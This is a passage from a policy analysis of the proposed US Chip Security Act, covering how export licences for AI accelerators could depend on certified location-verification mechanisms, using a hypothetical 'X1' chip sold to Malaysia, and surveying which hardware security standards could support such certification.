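Commerce would assess possible improvements, including methods to prevent tampering, within two years of enactment and annually for three years after that. It could require an improved mechanism up to two years after completing an assessment. The May 2025 bills said the Secretary "shall" impose the features found appropriate, but the June text says "may". Rehman, who describes herself as having no legal experience, calculates that better mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after the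 Act passes. That is correct if Commerce uses all the time available, but it could move faster.

### What would count as proof

The June text describes three kinds of mechanism that Commerce could use. An auditor could visit the buyer periodically and count the chips. A company could attest that it still had them. A trusted server could check a chip's location by exchanging messages with its software or firmware. The Secretary could also approve any other mechanism, or a combination, that can "verifiably demonstrate with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone illegally to a destination of concern.

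"Significant confidence" is not defined by a number or a threat model. For the X1, Commerce would need confidence both that the measured distance rules out China and that the reply came from the X1 itself, not from another device holding a stolen key. A check could establish the first much more reliably than the second, so a useful standard would have to set a separate requirement for each.

The phrase also applies only to the general category. The bill lists audits, company statements and server checks by name, so the Secretary need not make the same finding about them. Commerce would still have to ensure "reliable verification" overall, but the bill does not define that term either. For server checks, it adds only that the server must be "trusted" and the software or firmware "secure".

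A finding by the Secretary that server checks are acceptable would approve a method without certifying any particular chip. Two companies could both use server checks, one with a well-protected key and the other with a key that an owner could copy in an afternoon. A product certificate would distinguish between their chips. The June text would allow Commerce to require such a certificate, but also to accept both chips because they use an approved method.

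Using "diverted" instead of "located" makes the test easier to pass. Under the May 2025 bills, an exporter had to tell BIS about credible information that a chip was somewhere other than the location in its licence application. If the Malaysian buyer moved its X1s to Thailand without permission, that would count. Under the June text, the test is whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", meaning a country that is under a US arms embargo or that the Secretary designates. Thailand would count only if the Secretary designated it. This is simpler for a laboratory to test, because the check only has to rule out certain countries rather than find the right building.

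The June text would also have Commerce look for mechanisms that reveal whether someone has illegally "accessed" a chip. But its main requirement covers only diversion, so the required check would not catch a Chinese company using a chip remotely.

Audits have a different weakness. As Rehman points out, the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections, so a buyer who knew the date could prepare, as the smuggler with the 2,400 chips did. Commerce could require surprise visits in its rule, but the bill doesn't oblige it to.

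### When a company certifies its own chips

The July 2025 draft let a company headquartered in the United States, or its subsidiaries, comply through "periodic certifications" that all the company's chips were accounted for. The Secretary would also have to determine that the company kept the chips under continuous and sufficiently secure control. These certifications are company statements, like the exporters' declarations under the January 2026 rule, and do not certify the chips themselves.

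The June 2026 text calls these statements "attestations", which avoids one confusion but risks another, with remote attestation. A remote attestation comes from the chip itself, whereas the bill's attestations come from a company's managers and can be true or false however secure the chip is. The text also extends the company's duty of control to the repair and disposal of chips, when a chip could leave the inventory unnoticed. It still uses the verb "certifies" for the company's assurance that it has this control.

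Company statements could be good evidence where the company runs the data centre itself and has much to lose by lying. If an American cloud company installed the X1s in its own Malaysian facility, Commerce might accept a regular inventory and never use the chip's location check. If a local operator bought them, Commerce could accept its statements only after finding the operator reliable. The June text added this option for companies without American headquarters, but the condition about secure control still mentions only American-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries, so it is unclear what a foreign operator would have to prove.

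The Secretary could set different requirements for different regions and parties. For example, Commerce could accept inventories from large American cloud companies but demand location checks from less familiar buyers. A certificate would then matter most for the riskier sales, where the owner has the strongest reason to attack the chip.

Companies are already building tools that might qualify. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which Faisal says can track processors for US government audits. Under the June text, the Secretary could accept such software without first sending it to an outside laboratory.

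### Limits on what Commerce could demand

Under its rules of construction, the June text does not direct the Secretary to mandate a location check "that requires physical changes to hardware". The 2025 drafts had excluded any "hardware-based" check. The newer exclusion is narrower, because a check can use a security module and key already in the chip without requiring physical changes. The maker of the X1 could also voluntarily build in better hardware and ask Commerce to accept it.

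For certification, the clause matters most when a chip fails testing. Suppose a laboratory finds that an owner can extract the location key from a competitor's chip, and that only a redesigned circuit would prevent this. The Act would not direct Commerce to order the redesign. Commerce could reject the mechanism and rely on audits instead, or use its other powers under export law, which the Act leaves intact. The clause therefore makes a certificate based on new hardware an unlikely first choice, though it does not ban hardware requirements outright.

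The same rules exclude any duty to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's capability, such as kill switches and geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside a set area), or that "meaningfully" weaken its cybersecurity. The word "meaningfully", which was not in the 2025 drafts, gives Commerce some leeway when a feature adds a small risk. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raised the issue of new risks against the original bill.

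The Secretary could also waive the requirements entirely. Under the 2025 drafts, Commerce first had to issue a Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology, and find that the rule had not solved the problem of competing foreign chips. It also had to give Congress seven days' notice. The June text drops the precondition about the rule. Instead, the Secretary must determine that the mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security, and that existing export powers have not dealt adequately with foreign chips outside the requirement. The Secretary must also consult State, Defense and Energy, and send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis at least 30 days in advance.

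Those conditions are demanding, but the possibility of a waiver could still discourage investment. A laboratory might buy equipment and train staff for chip evaluations, then lose its customers if Commerce suspended the requirement. Chip makers that had paid for certificates would get nothing for their money unless BIS continued to reward them in its licensing decisions.

### How NIST could still enter

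Because the Secretary of Commerce oversees both BIS and NIST, the Secretary could involve NIST through an internal instruction. NIST could be asked to define "significant confidence" for location checks, and BIS could be told to cite that definition in the final rule. The June text supports this approach, since it requires consultation with security experts and calls for mechanisms "aligned with best practices in security". But a later Secretary could cancel the arrangement just as easily. Congress could give NIST a firmer role by naming it in the statute, but would also need to specify who tests products and who issues certificates.

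Money is also a constraint. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee's version would cost $12 million between 2026 and 2031, if Congress appropriated the funds. That is less than half of the $30 million that Ammann and Dalrymple proposed spending over three years to build a single prototype. The $12 million could pay for officials to write and supervise a rule, but probably not for a government laboratory to test each new chip by attacking it. Chip makers could pay for evaluations themselves, as Burga proposed.

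Commerce would have some power to obtain the information that evaluators need. To maintain a record of exported chips, it could require designers, manufacturers, sellers and others in the supply chain to provide essential information about the security mechanisms. The 2025 bills applied this duty only to holders of export licences or other authorisations. The wider version could help officials find out which firmware a chip runs, but because its stated purpose is to maintain the record, Commerce might struggle to use it to demand full circuit designs for testing.

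The June text also doesn't make anyone responsible for withdrawing a certificate. If Commerce included the optional reporting duty in its final rule, companies would have to tell BIS when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, including when they found evidence of tampering. They would first have a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. BIS might learn that one X1 had stopped responding, or that its owner had tried to extract the key. But the text doesn't assign anyone to determine whether the same attack would work on every other X1, or to tell exporters to stop relying on the design.

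The bill comes closest to an evaluation in its later assessments of improved mechanisms. Commerce would have to examine how vulnerable each method is to tampering and estimate the cost of defeating it at scale. It could also support research to update threat models. A certifying body would need this information before approving the X1, but Commerce could deliver its first assessment a year after the initial requirement took effect.

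## How would a certificate affect an export licence?

A certificate would help the maker of the X1 only if BIS treated certified chips better than others. CNAS calls this conditional licensing, where the terms of an export licence depend on the chip's security features. A January 2026 rule on sales to China already works similarly, but it rewards limits on performance rather than resistance to attack.

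### Presumed approval and presumed denial

BIS reviews each licence application under a policy set for that kind of chip and destination. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the licence unless they find a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. In case-by-case review, they start with neither presumption.

In December 2024 CNAS suggested using licensing presumptions as reward and penalty. In its example, chips with secure location verification would have a presumption of approval for export to the United Arab Emirates, Vietnam and other countries that worried US officials, and chips without it would have a presumption of denial. Exporters to these countries already had a presumption of approval, so certified chips would have kept their existing terms, and the incentive would have come from the worse terms for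 uncertified ones.

CNAS proposed extending the scheme later to operating licences and limits on links between chips, which would make a smuggled chip less useful. It also warned that countries where smuggling had occurred might be the next to face stricter controls if exporters could not offer such assurance. Two years later BIS imposed its new licence requirement on Malaysia and four other countries, citing the risk of diversion.

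### Ten thousand X1s for Malaysia

Suppose BIS adopted CNAS's presumptions for Malaysia. The maker of the X1 applies to sell ten thousand chips to a local data-centre operator and attaches the chip's certificate. A licensing officer confirms that the certificate is still valid and covers the model and firmware in the order. The officer then looks for reasons to refuse, such as a hidden Chinese owner, and grants the licence if he or she finds none. A competitor with an equally fast but uncertified chip would have to overcome a presumption of denial, perhaps by offering frequent inspections.

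In a hypothetical case, if the order would earn the maker $100 million in profit once approved, and the chance of approval is 90 per cent with the certificate and 10 per cent without it, the certificate adds $80 million to the expected profit. It would also help with every later order for the same model. The maker could therefore afford an expensive evaluation.

The benefit depends heavily on the buyer, however, because BIS's 2026 rules treat companies in Malaysia differently according to their owners and customers.

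| Buyer in Malaysia | Current position | Effect of a certificate under CNAS's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company with US headquarters and no large Chinese customers | Exempt from the Malaysia licence requirement if the exporter files reports | None |
| Local operator with mainly local customers | Licence required | Presumed approval instead of presumed denial |
| Local operator that supplies Chinese companies with computing power above the November rule's threshold | Licence required, with case-by-case review | Little, because a location check does not identify remote users |
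| Subsidiary of a Chinese company | Licence required, with a presumption of denial | None, unless BIS changed its policy on Chinese-owned buyers |

Location checks would also produce evidence for later licensing decisions. If 300 of the X1s stopped responding to the checks, BIS could question the operator and refuse to license its next order. CNAS expects such evidence to show which countries or companies help smugglers, which BIS could then target with bans and sanctions. Honest Malaysian buyers would then face less risk of restrictions because of smugglers nearby.

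### Promises about future markets

A chip maker has to pay for secure hardware long before it can apply for a certificate, so CNAS wanted Commerce to promise market access beforehand, through what its January 2024 report calls "advance export market commitments". These are modelled on advance market commitments, binding contracts in which a government guarantees a market for a product that nobody has yet developed. Governments have used such contracts to encourage work on vaccines.

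Commerce could promise to drop the presumption of denial for lower-risk customers in China, or not to extend export controls to new countries. It could also replace broad controls with narrower ones on particular users and uses. CNAS argues that none of this requires public money, because the controls cost chip firms so much revenue that market access is a strong incentive by itself.

CNAS suggested a quicker measure for exports already planned to places with a high risk of diversion. Firms could use a firmware update to install an early form of operating licence, linked to the terms of the export licence. CNAS presents this as an extra precaution, and it could not be relied on for much more than that until the hardware was strengthened.

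Chip firms may not believe a promise about future markets. A vaccine company can enforce a contract, but BIS can change its export rules quickly. BIS put its January 2026 rule into effect on the day of publication without taking public comments beforehand, as the Export Control Reform Act allows. If Commerce had promised in 2024 not to extend controls to new countries for chips with approved features, it would have had to exempt those chips from the November 2026 requirement for Malaysia, and a new administration might have preferred to break the promise.

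### What the executive branch has offered

In its October 2023 request for comments on hardware that limits AI training, BIS offered a larger benefit than presumed approval. Chips with such hardware "could then be exempted" from the relevant control categories, as quoted by CNAS, so they would not need a licence under those categories. The X1's location check would not have qualified, since a chip in a permitted country can still train a dangerous model. A cap on connections between chips would have been closer to what BIS wanted.

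The Bureau of Industry and Security's docket (2023) lists 41 comments on the rule that contained the request, though the rule also covered many other subjects. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, answered that Nvidia's H100 and similar chips already had hardware for storing keys and protecting memory. It concluded that hardware governance would not impose serious costs on the leading chip companies. That may be true of the basic components, but they would also need protection against the chip's owner before they could be certified.

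In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its AI Diffusion rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. BIS promised large clusters of chips to foreign organisations and countries that accepted "certain safety and security mitigations". The rule also revised the Data Center Validated End User programme, under which BIS approves data-centre operators in advance. This approach makes BIS depend on the operator, and approval doesn't help once someone has removed a chip from the data centre, whereas a certified location check could.

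Companies were due to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025, but on 13 May BIS announced that it would not enforce it. The rule still remained legally in effect, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress.

The July 2025 AI Action Plan called for exploring location verification but did not commit BIS to better licence terms for chips with the feature. The Chip Security Act, as introduced, would require Commerce to report on whether such features could justify more flexible controls.

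On 26 February 2026 BIS sent the White House's regulatory reviewers a rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation", meant to replace the AI Diffusion rule with a simpler framework. BIS withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reported that a US official told Reuters the proposal had never got beyond an early draft. BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion rule on 19 November 2026, having never enforced it.

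This history is discouraging for chip makers. BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion rule four months after publishing it, while CNAS's shortest estimate for developing adequate hardware security is 18 months. A company that had started developing a feature for the rule would have lost the expected benefit long before it had anything to certify.

### Laboratory tests for the H200

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to approved customers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its rule five weeks later, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Applicants who provide the required certifications, or commit to provide them before export, receive case-by-case review, while all others face a presumption of denial.

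The certifications cover much more than testing. For example, the total computing power of a chip model exported to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its American customers have received. In *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff warned of "certification risk" and expected exporters with the "courage and wherewithal to apply" to receive licences. Case-by-case review is a weak incentive for chip makers to complete that much paperwork, and CNAS's presumption of approval would be a stronger one.

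The independent tests must take place in the United States and apply to chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The laboratory confirms that the chips do not exceed the specifications in the licence application and gives the exporter a certification to submit to BIS before shipment. Chips sent to China directly from a factory abroad remain under the presumption of denial, so an exporter that wants case-by-case review has to bring them to the United States first.

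The exporter chooses a laboratory that meets the rule's criteria and gives BIS its name and address. No agency approves the laboratory in advance, but BIS can disqualify it at any time and for any reason. Every exporter that uses the laboratory then loses access to case-by-case review until it names a qualified replacement.

This arrangement may be good enough for performance, because if one laboratory reports the wrong memory bandwidth, a second can repeat the measurement and expose the error. Testing a sample also makes sense, since the main worry is that some chips in a shipment differ from their description.

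Resistance to attack is harder to measure. Suppose two engineers spend six weeks trying to extract the X1's key and fail. The laboratory can report this, but it cannot conclude that five engineers with a year and better equipment would also fail. A laboratory that made a half-hearted attempt could also produce the same clean report as one that did its best, so a standard has to set the minimum effort in advance. Testing more chips would not help much, because a design flaw is present in every chip.

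Even a performance test can depend on security. If a maker used firmware to keep a fast chip below the BIS limit, the laboratory's measurement would stay correct after delivery only if the buyer could not change the firmware. The January rule does not require the laboratory to check whether the buyer could change it.

### When the certificate is wrong

The main objection to linking licences to certificates is that a mistaken certificate could then do a lot of harm. An officer who misjudges one Malaysian buyer allows one bad sale. If a laboratory overlooked a way to copy the X1's key, BIS might presume approval for X1 sales in every country that accepted the certificate, and its officers would have less reason to examine each order closely. BIS could correct the policy later but could not easily recover the chips already sold.

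The link also gives companies a reason to press whoever issues the certificate for a quick and favourable decision. In the example above, $80 million of expected profit depends on the X1's result, which is probably far more than any laboratory would earn from testing it. A public certifier could also come under political pressure. In the H200 case, the president had announced the sales before BIS published its testing rule, so a laboratory that found a serious problem would have held up sales that the White House wanted.

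The January rule partly addresses laboratories' conflicts of interest by barring any laboratory that has a financial interest in the deal or would gain anything from the export beyond the testing fee. BIS expects this to produce unbiased results. But the exporter still chooses the laboratory and pays the fee, so a strict laboratory could lose customers. The threat of disqualification counters this pressure, because exporters have reason to avoid a laboratory that BIS might reject. That threat is much more credible when a laboratory measures bandwidth, which BIS can have measured again, than when it tests resistance to attacks, which it may not have tried very hard to carry out.

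CNAS's plan to try features in easier settings first would limit the damage from a mistaken certificate. The damage would also depend on the reward for certification. In the Vietnam and Emirates example, certified chips would keep the terms they already had, so a worthless certificate would leave the controls no weaker than before. Burga makes the same argument for his own scheme. That argument does not apply to CNAS's suggestion of easier terms for some customers in China, where a mistaken certificate could allow exports that BIS would otherwise have refused.

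Malaysia is somewhere in between. BIS now regards it as a diversion risk, so presumed approval for the X1 would weaken the controls unless officials already grant most applications. Officials could reduce the risk by licensing a thousand chips first and the other nine thousand only after several months of successful location checks. The checks would reveal chips that went missing or stopped responding, but they would not catch an owner who had copied the keys.

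## Which existing standards could a chip be tested against?

Laboratories would need a standard that matched what the certificate is meant to prove before BIS could presume approval for certified chips. No existing standard covers everything the X1 would have to do. FIPS 140-3 covers the most important part, the secrecy of the key the chip uses to sign its location replies. Other documents deal with firmware, attestation or the review of a company's code. None of them covers the conclusion about the chip's location, accurate metering or a cap on connections. They also offer little on the link between the security module and the chip's other circuits, or on physical protection for the whole board.

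For this purpose, the X1 is an accelerator (a processor built for AI arithmetic) that draws more than a kilowatt and sits with its memory on a liquid-cooled board. The security module, which holds the private key, takes up a small part of the silicon. The arithmetic units, memory and network links are outside it.

### FIPS 140-3: one boundary, four levels

A chipmaker that wants a FIPS 140-3 certificate first draws a boundary around the module it wants a laboratory to test. ISO/IEC (2025) calls this the cryptographic boundary, an "explicitly defined perimeter" that contains all the module's hardware, software and firmware. The certificate covers only what is inside the boundary, so a chipmaker can truthfully advertise a certified module in a chip that no laboratory has examined as a whole.

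NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), known as FIPS 140-3, takes its requirements from one international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, and its test methods from another, ISO/IEC 24759. The United States and Canada, which run the validation programme together, may change certain details. FIPS 140-3 uses the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 19790, with corrections from 2015. A new edition replaced it in February 2025, but nine months later NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards* still referred to the 2012 edition.

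The new edition defines attestation and adds an annex that lists approved methods for it. A laboratory that works from the 2012 edition does not have that list, so BIS could not assume that a FIPS certificate covered the X1's remote attestation.

The standard has eleven areas of requirements, including self-tests, firmware security and physical security, with up to four levels in each. A higher level means better protection around the cryptographic techniques, which are the same at every level. A module can have different levels in different areas. For the X1, BIS would care most about the level for physical security.

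| Level | Main physical demands | Value against an owner who wants the X1's key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components | Very little |
| 2 | An opaque covering, and a coating, seal or lock that shows damage | Useful if somebody inspects the chip afterwards |
| 3 | A hard coating or strong enclosure; erasure of unprotected keys if someone opens a cover; protection against abnormal voltage and temperature, or tests showing that they do no harm | The owner needs skill and equipment, and may destroy the chip |
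| 4 | A hard coating that resists removal, or an envelope that detects penetration and erases keys; active protection against abnormal voltage and temperature; defences against deliberately induced faults | The strongest protection in the standard, though still not proof against every attack |

An owner may also be able to learn the key without opening anything, by measuring the module's power use or radio emissions while it signs messages (a side-channel attack). Requirements on such non-invasive attacks were the main addition in FIPS 140-3. For Levels 3 and 4, atsec (2019), a company that tests security products, cites ISO/IEC 17825 as the source of the test metrics. But NIST may substitute its own metrics, and its November 2025 list still showed a revised version of those metrics as a draft from August 2021. BIS should therefore ask which side-channel tests the laboratory ran rather than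 infer them from the level.

Failing these tests can be expensive. According to NIST's *Hardware Security*, designers can measure power leakage accurately only after the chip is made, by collecting millions of power traces. If the X1's module leaked its key, the maker might have to redesign the silicon. NIST plans to develop tools that estimate the leakage during design.

FIPS 140-3 was also designed against a different kind of attacker. NIST wrote it to help protect sensitive government and commercial data from people such as hackers, political activists and economic competitors. Its primary goal is to make any attack cost more than the attacker could gain. That goal makes sense for the X1 too, but a smuggler already owns the chips and can spread the cost of a repeatable attack over ten thousand of them.

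NIST states that conformance is not enough to ensure a module is secure. It makes the module's operator responsible for judging whether the protection is sufficient. The X1's operator is the Malaysian buyer, whose honesty is in question, so BIS would have to make that judgement itself.

### What a certificate for the module would support

The maker would probably draw the boundary around the security module, since a laboratory can examine a small block much more easily than a whole accelerator. The validation programme allows this. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 CMVP Management Manual* includes an application type called "Port Sub Chip", for a validated block that a maker moves into another chip. In September 2025 the programme issued guidance on reusing evidence from physical tests, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements*. A chip company could therefore spread the cost of one module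 over several generations of accelerators.

Not all of the evidence would transfer. The module needs random numbers to create keys, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Navigating FIPS 140-3* explains that sources of random numbers depend heavily on the manufacturing process, voltage, temperature and circuit layout. A source that worked well in a cool network card might behave differently next to the X1's arithmetic units. If it became predictable, an owner might be able to guess the key without touching the hardware.

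If those conditions were met, a certificate would be good evidence that the module creates, stores, uses and erases the key according to the standard, and that its physical protection passed the tests for the stated level. This would be the most valuable evidence a FIPS certificate could provide for the X1.

It would also support the maker's claims about self-tests. A FIPS module checks that its cryptographic functions work and enters an error state if they do not. atsec's 2020 summary of the changes in FIPS 140-3 lists an optional "degraded mode", in which a module keeps some functions running after an error. A standard for location checks would have to specify whether a module may still sign location replies in this mode, since otherwise a partly broken X1 could keep answering them.

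The certificate's support for firmware loading is narrower. The laboratory checks that the module accepts only authentic firmware for itself. The module may also check signatures on the accelerator's main firmware, but the certificate would not show that the accelerator will not run a version the module rejects. A signature check alone would accept an old, genuine version with a known flaw, so the X1 needs a separate rule against rolling back to such a version.

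A FIPS certificate would make it more credible that a reply came from the X1's own key, but it would not support the conclusion that the X1 is in Malaysia. Whether the reply rules out China depends on how long it took, where the servers are and how somebody interprets the delay, all of which are outside the certified module.

Certifying the module also would not show that it belongs with the accelerator. Many modern packages combine several small pieces of silicon, called chiplets, and the X1's maker might put the security module on its own chiplet. An owner could try to detach that chiplet and leave it in Malaysia to answer location checks, while the arithmetic chiplets ran in China with a substitute. The check would then give the wrong location even though the key never left the certified module. To prevent this, the arithmetic chiplets must not run without their original module, and a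 laboratory must test that they don't.

### Common Criteria: the maker's claims come first

Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating the security of IT products, could cover more of the X1 because it doesn't prescribe one list of requirements. The maker writes a document called a security target, which describes the product, the threats it faces, the assumptions about its surroundings and the protections the maker claims for it. A laboratory then tests those claims. Governments or industry groups can also write a protection profile, a common set of requirements for one type of product, so that buyers can compare certificates.

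A security target for the X1 could therefore include the connection between the module and the arithmetic units, which a FIPS boundary around the module would leave out. It could also name the owner as an attacker. But a maker could instead write a target that assumes a trustworthy owner and a locked data centre, which would make the certificate nearly useless to BIS, so an official has to read the target before relying on the certificate.

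Under this method, evaluators of secure chips also rate an attack by the time, expertise, equipment, knowledge of the design and access to samples it requires. A profile could therefore set the strength of attack that the chip must resist, which would help with the earlier problem of the two engineers who spent six weeks on the X1 and failed.

Common Criteria certificates often carry an evaluation assurance level (EAL) from 1 to 7, which mainly reflects how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, not how many protections it has. If the security target left out a chip's location check, BIS could not use even an EAL5 certificate as evidence that the check works. Member countries recognise certain certificates from one another, which could appeal to allied governments, but somebody would first have to write a suitable protection profile for AI accelerators.

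### Firmware recovery and location labels

NIST's SP 800-193, a 2018 guideline on firmware resilience, describes how a device should protect its firmware, detect unauthorised changes and recover from them. A laboratory could turn many of its recommendations into tests for the X1, for example by corrupting the firmware and checking whether the chip detects the change and restores a good version. A pass would be evidence that an intruder could not easily make lasting changes to the firmware.

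*Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022) cites that guideline for recovery from firmware attacks and setup mistakes. In both cases the owner wants the genuine firmware back, but a smuggler wants to keep the altered firmware and would try to disable recovery. A laboratory would therefore have to test the X1's recovery mechanism while someone was trying to stop it.

NIST IR 8320 explains techniques for securing servers but does not set a pass mark. It describes a chain of trust, in which each piece of firmware calculates a digital fingerprint of the next before handing over control. A remote service can compare the fingerprints with a list of approved versions. In the report's example, the cloud operator writes that list. If the Malaysian operator wrote the list for the X1, it could approve its own modified firmware, so the maker, BIS or another party would have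 to control the list.

IR 8320 also has a section on "trusted location", but the scheme it describes is much weaker than what BIS needs. An administrator gives a server a location label, and a hardware security chip stores a fingerprint of the label. The server then includes that fingerprint in its attestation. This makes the label hard to alter secretly, which is useful to a cloud customer whose data must stay in one country. But the hardware does not measure where the server is. If someone labelled an X1 "Malaysia" and moved it to China, the label could remain valid.

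### Caliptra and S.A.F.E.

CNAS also wanted NIST to consider work by the Open Compute Project, an industry consortium. According to CNAS, nearly every large semiconductor and computing company belongs to the consortium, so a specification from the group could spread quickly.

Caliptra is the group's open design for a root of trust, the component that starts first and checks the rest of the chip. It can verify firmware and sign attestations. The maker of the X1 could build its security module from Caliptra, and a laboratory could check that the module follows the specification. That would show that the X1 uses a design outsiders can inspect, but not that the factory built it correctly or that the key is safe from a determined owner, because chips with the same design can have very different physical protection.

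Petrie and colleagues suggest extending Caliptra, or a similar open design called OpenTitan, into the processor that would enforce rules in their flexHEG system. Independent testing of OpenTitan is under way. Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, announced in *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* that it would test the design against advanced physical and logical attacks, in a laboratory that already does Common Criteria work. The X1's designers could learn from the results which protections hold up in practice, although they would still have to test their own chip.

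Under the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) programme, a device maker hires an approved reviewer to look for security flaws, and the reviewer issues a short report on a particular firmware version. A large customer can rely on that report instead of demanding its own review, though a new firmware version may need another one. For the X1, the programme could provide evidence that an expert had read the code behind the location check. It is much less suitable for showing that the silicon resists attacks that use electron microscopes.

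### Protecting a large, hot board

Petrie and colleagues found that no applicable standard exists for tamper protection on AI chips. This finding concerns more than the security module, because their proposed enclosure would also surround the accelerator and its memory. Its response to tampering could include permanently disabling the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

In principle, the X1's maker could draw the FIPS boundary around the whole board, since Corsec's *FIPS 140-3* lists modules made of several chips among the physical forms the standard allows. But the usual defences suit the board poorly. Makers of small security devices can wrap the circuits in a fine wire mesh and fill the space with hard resin. On the X1, the resin would trap heat, and the mesh would need openings for coolant pipes, heavy power connections and high-speed cables. A probe could enter through any of these openings.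 The enclosure must also tolerate years of vibration and temperature changes without a false alarm, which could wipe a working chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars.

CSA Group's *ISO/IEC TS 30104:2015* (2015) surveys physical attacks, from simple ones to those that need trained people and considerable resources, and offers guidance on designing and testing tamper protection. A NIST working group could start from it, but the guidance is general. Someone would still have to decide how long an accelerator's enclosure must resist attack, how coolant may enter, and how many false alarms are acceptable.

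Until then, tamper evidence may be the more realistic goal. Petrie and colleagues expect early systems to rely on locks, seals, simple sensors and security cameras, and they propose research on adding seals and cameras to accelerators already in use. CNAS argues that an enclosure need not be perfect to deter people if tampering is expensive or likely to destroy the chip. A standard for seals on server racks would be much easier to write than one for a sealed board, but it would be of little use if the owner could refuse inspections.

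Work in 2026 has not filled the gap. According to NIST, participants at its January workshop on secure hardware asked for guidance on AI hardware and chiplets, standardised testing, and "tiered assurance", meaning several grades of evidence for different risks. All of these would help with the X1. But *Workshop on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware Into Standards* (Rekhi, Goren and Guo, 2026) lists them as priorities for future work, and the workshop did not produce a standard that a laboratory could apply.

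In May 2026 the industry group GlobalPlatform (2026) launched Pavona, a library of open chip designs whose intended uses include AI accelerators. Two complete designs have already gone to manufacture. One is a standalone root of trust, and the other is a root of trust for packages made of chiplets, which uses TSMC's advanced 3-nanometre process. The twelve founding members include Meta, Qualcomm and the AI chip company Tenstorrent. Pavona could save the X1's maker years of work on the security module.

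GlobalPlatform describes its Pavona designs as "certification-ready" and aligned with FIPS 140-3 and Common Criteria. Tenstorrent's chief executive called the root of trust "certified", a claim found nowhere else in the announcement. IoT Business News' *GlobalPlatform's Pavona Brings Open Silicon Security Closer to IoT Design-In* notes that alignment does not automatically certify products that use the designs. The maker of the X1 would still have to submit its own module, and Pavona does not offer a tested enclosure for a liquid-cooled board.

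### Certificates that components already hold

Several small components that could sit near an AI chip already have security certificates. STMicroelectronics' trusted platform modules, which are small security chips for computers and servers, have FIPS 140-3 certificates, according to the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body. Winbond has a Common Criteria certificate at EAL5+ for a secure flash memory. These certificates show that laboratories can evaluate the kinds of parts governance features depend on, but they don't cover the AI chip itself.

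Data-centre AI chips may hold certificates for individual blocks, so officials need to check a maker's claim to have a "FIPS-certified" chip against NIST's public database of validated modules. Each entry identifies what the laboratory tested. If it lists only a cryptographic engine, the certificate does not cover the chip's location check, connections or enclosure.

The certificate's date also matters. All remaining FIPS 140-2 validations were on NIST's historical list by 21 September 2026, according to Entrust's *What Is FIPS 140-3?*, and NIST advises agencies not to use that list for procurement. A module with an older certificate may still be sound, but BIS would have good reason to ask for a current one.

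### Features and standards compared

In the table, "covered" means a document gives a laboratory most of the requirements it would need. "Partly" means it addresses only part of the feature or would need substantial additions. The Common Criteria column is based only on requirements already in common use for secure chips, because a new protection profile could in principle include any of these features. The marks are judgements about the X1, not official ratings.

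| Feature of the X1 | FIPS 140-3 | Common Criteria | SP 800-193 | IR 8320 | Caliptra | S.A.F.E. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating, storing and using the key | Covered | Covered | Missing | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Self-tests of cryptographic functions | Covered | Covered | Missing | Missing | Partly | Partly |
| Accepting only genuine firmware | Partly | Covered | Covered | Partly | Covered | Partly |
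| Remote attestation | Partly | Partly | Missing | Partly | Covered | Partly |
| Tamper resistance of the security module | Covered | Covered | Missing | Missing | Partly | Missing |
| Link between the module and the rest of the chip | Missing | Partly | Missing | Missing | Partly | Missing |
| Tamper protection for the whole board | Partly | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Conclusion about the chip's location | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
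| Operating licence | Partly | Partly | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Accurate metering | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Cap on connections to other chips | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |

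## How could a laboratory test a location check?

No existing standard describes how a laboratory should judge whether the X1 is in Malaysia. Most proponents favour estimating how far away a chip is by timing its reply to a message, which is one of the mechanisms the Chip Security Act lists as acceptable. GPS is more precise, but its signals rarely get through the walls of a data centre and are cheap to fake, according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024).

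### From a delay to a distance

A trusted server in a known place, often called a landmark, sends the X1 a challenge, which is a random number the server has never used before, and starts a clock. The X1 signs the number with its private key and sends it back. The server stops the clock, which gives the round-trip time, and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the reply came from a device that holds the X1's key.

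No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum. The message has to travel to the chip and back, so a round trip of *T* milliseconds means the chip is at most 150 × *T* km from the server. A 5 ms round trip puts it within 750 km, and a 15 ms round trip within 2,250 km.

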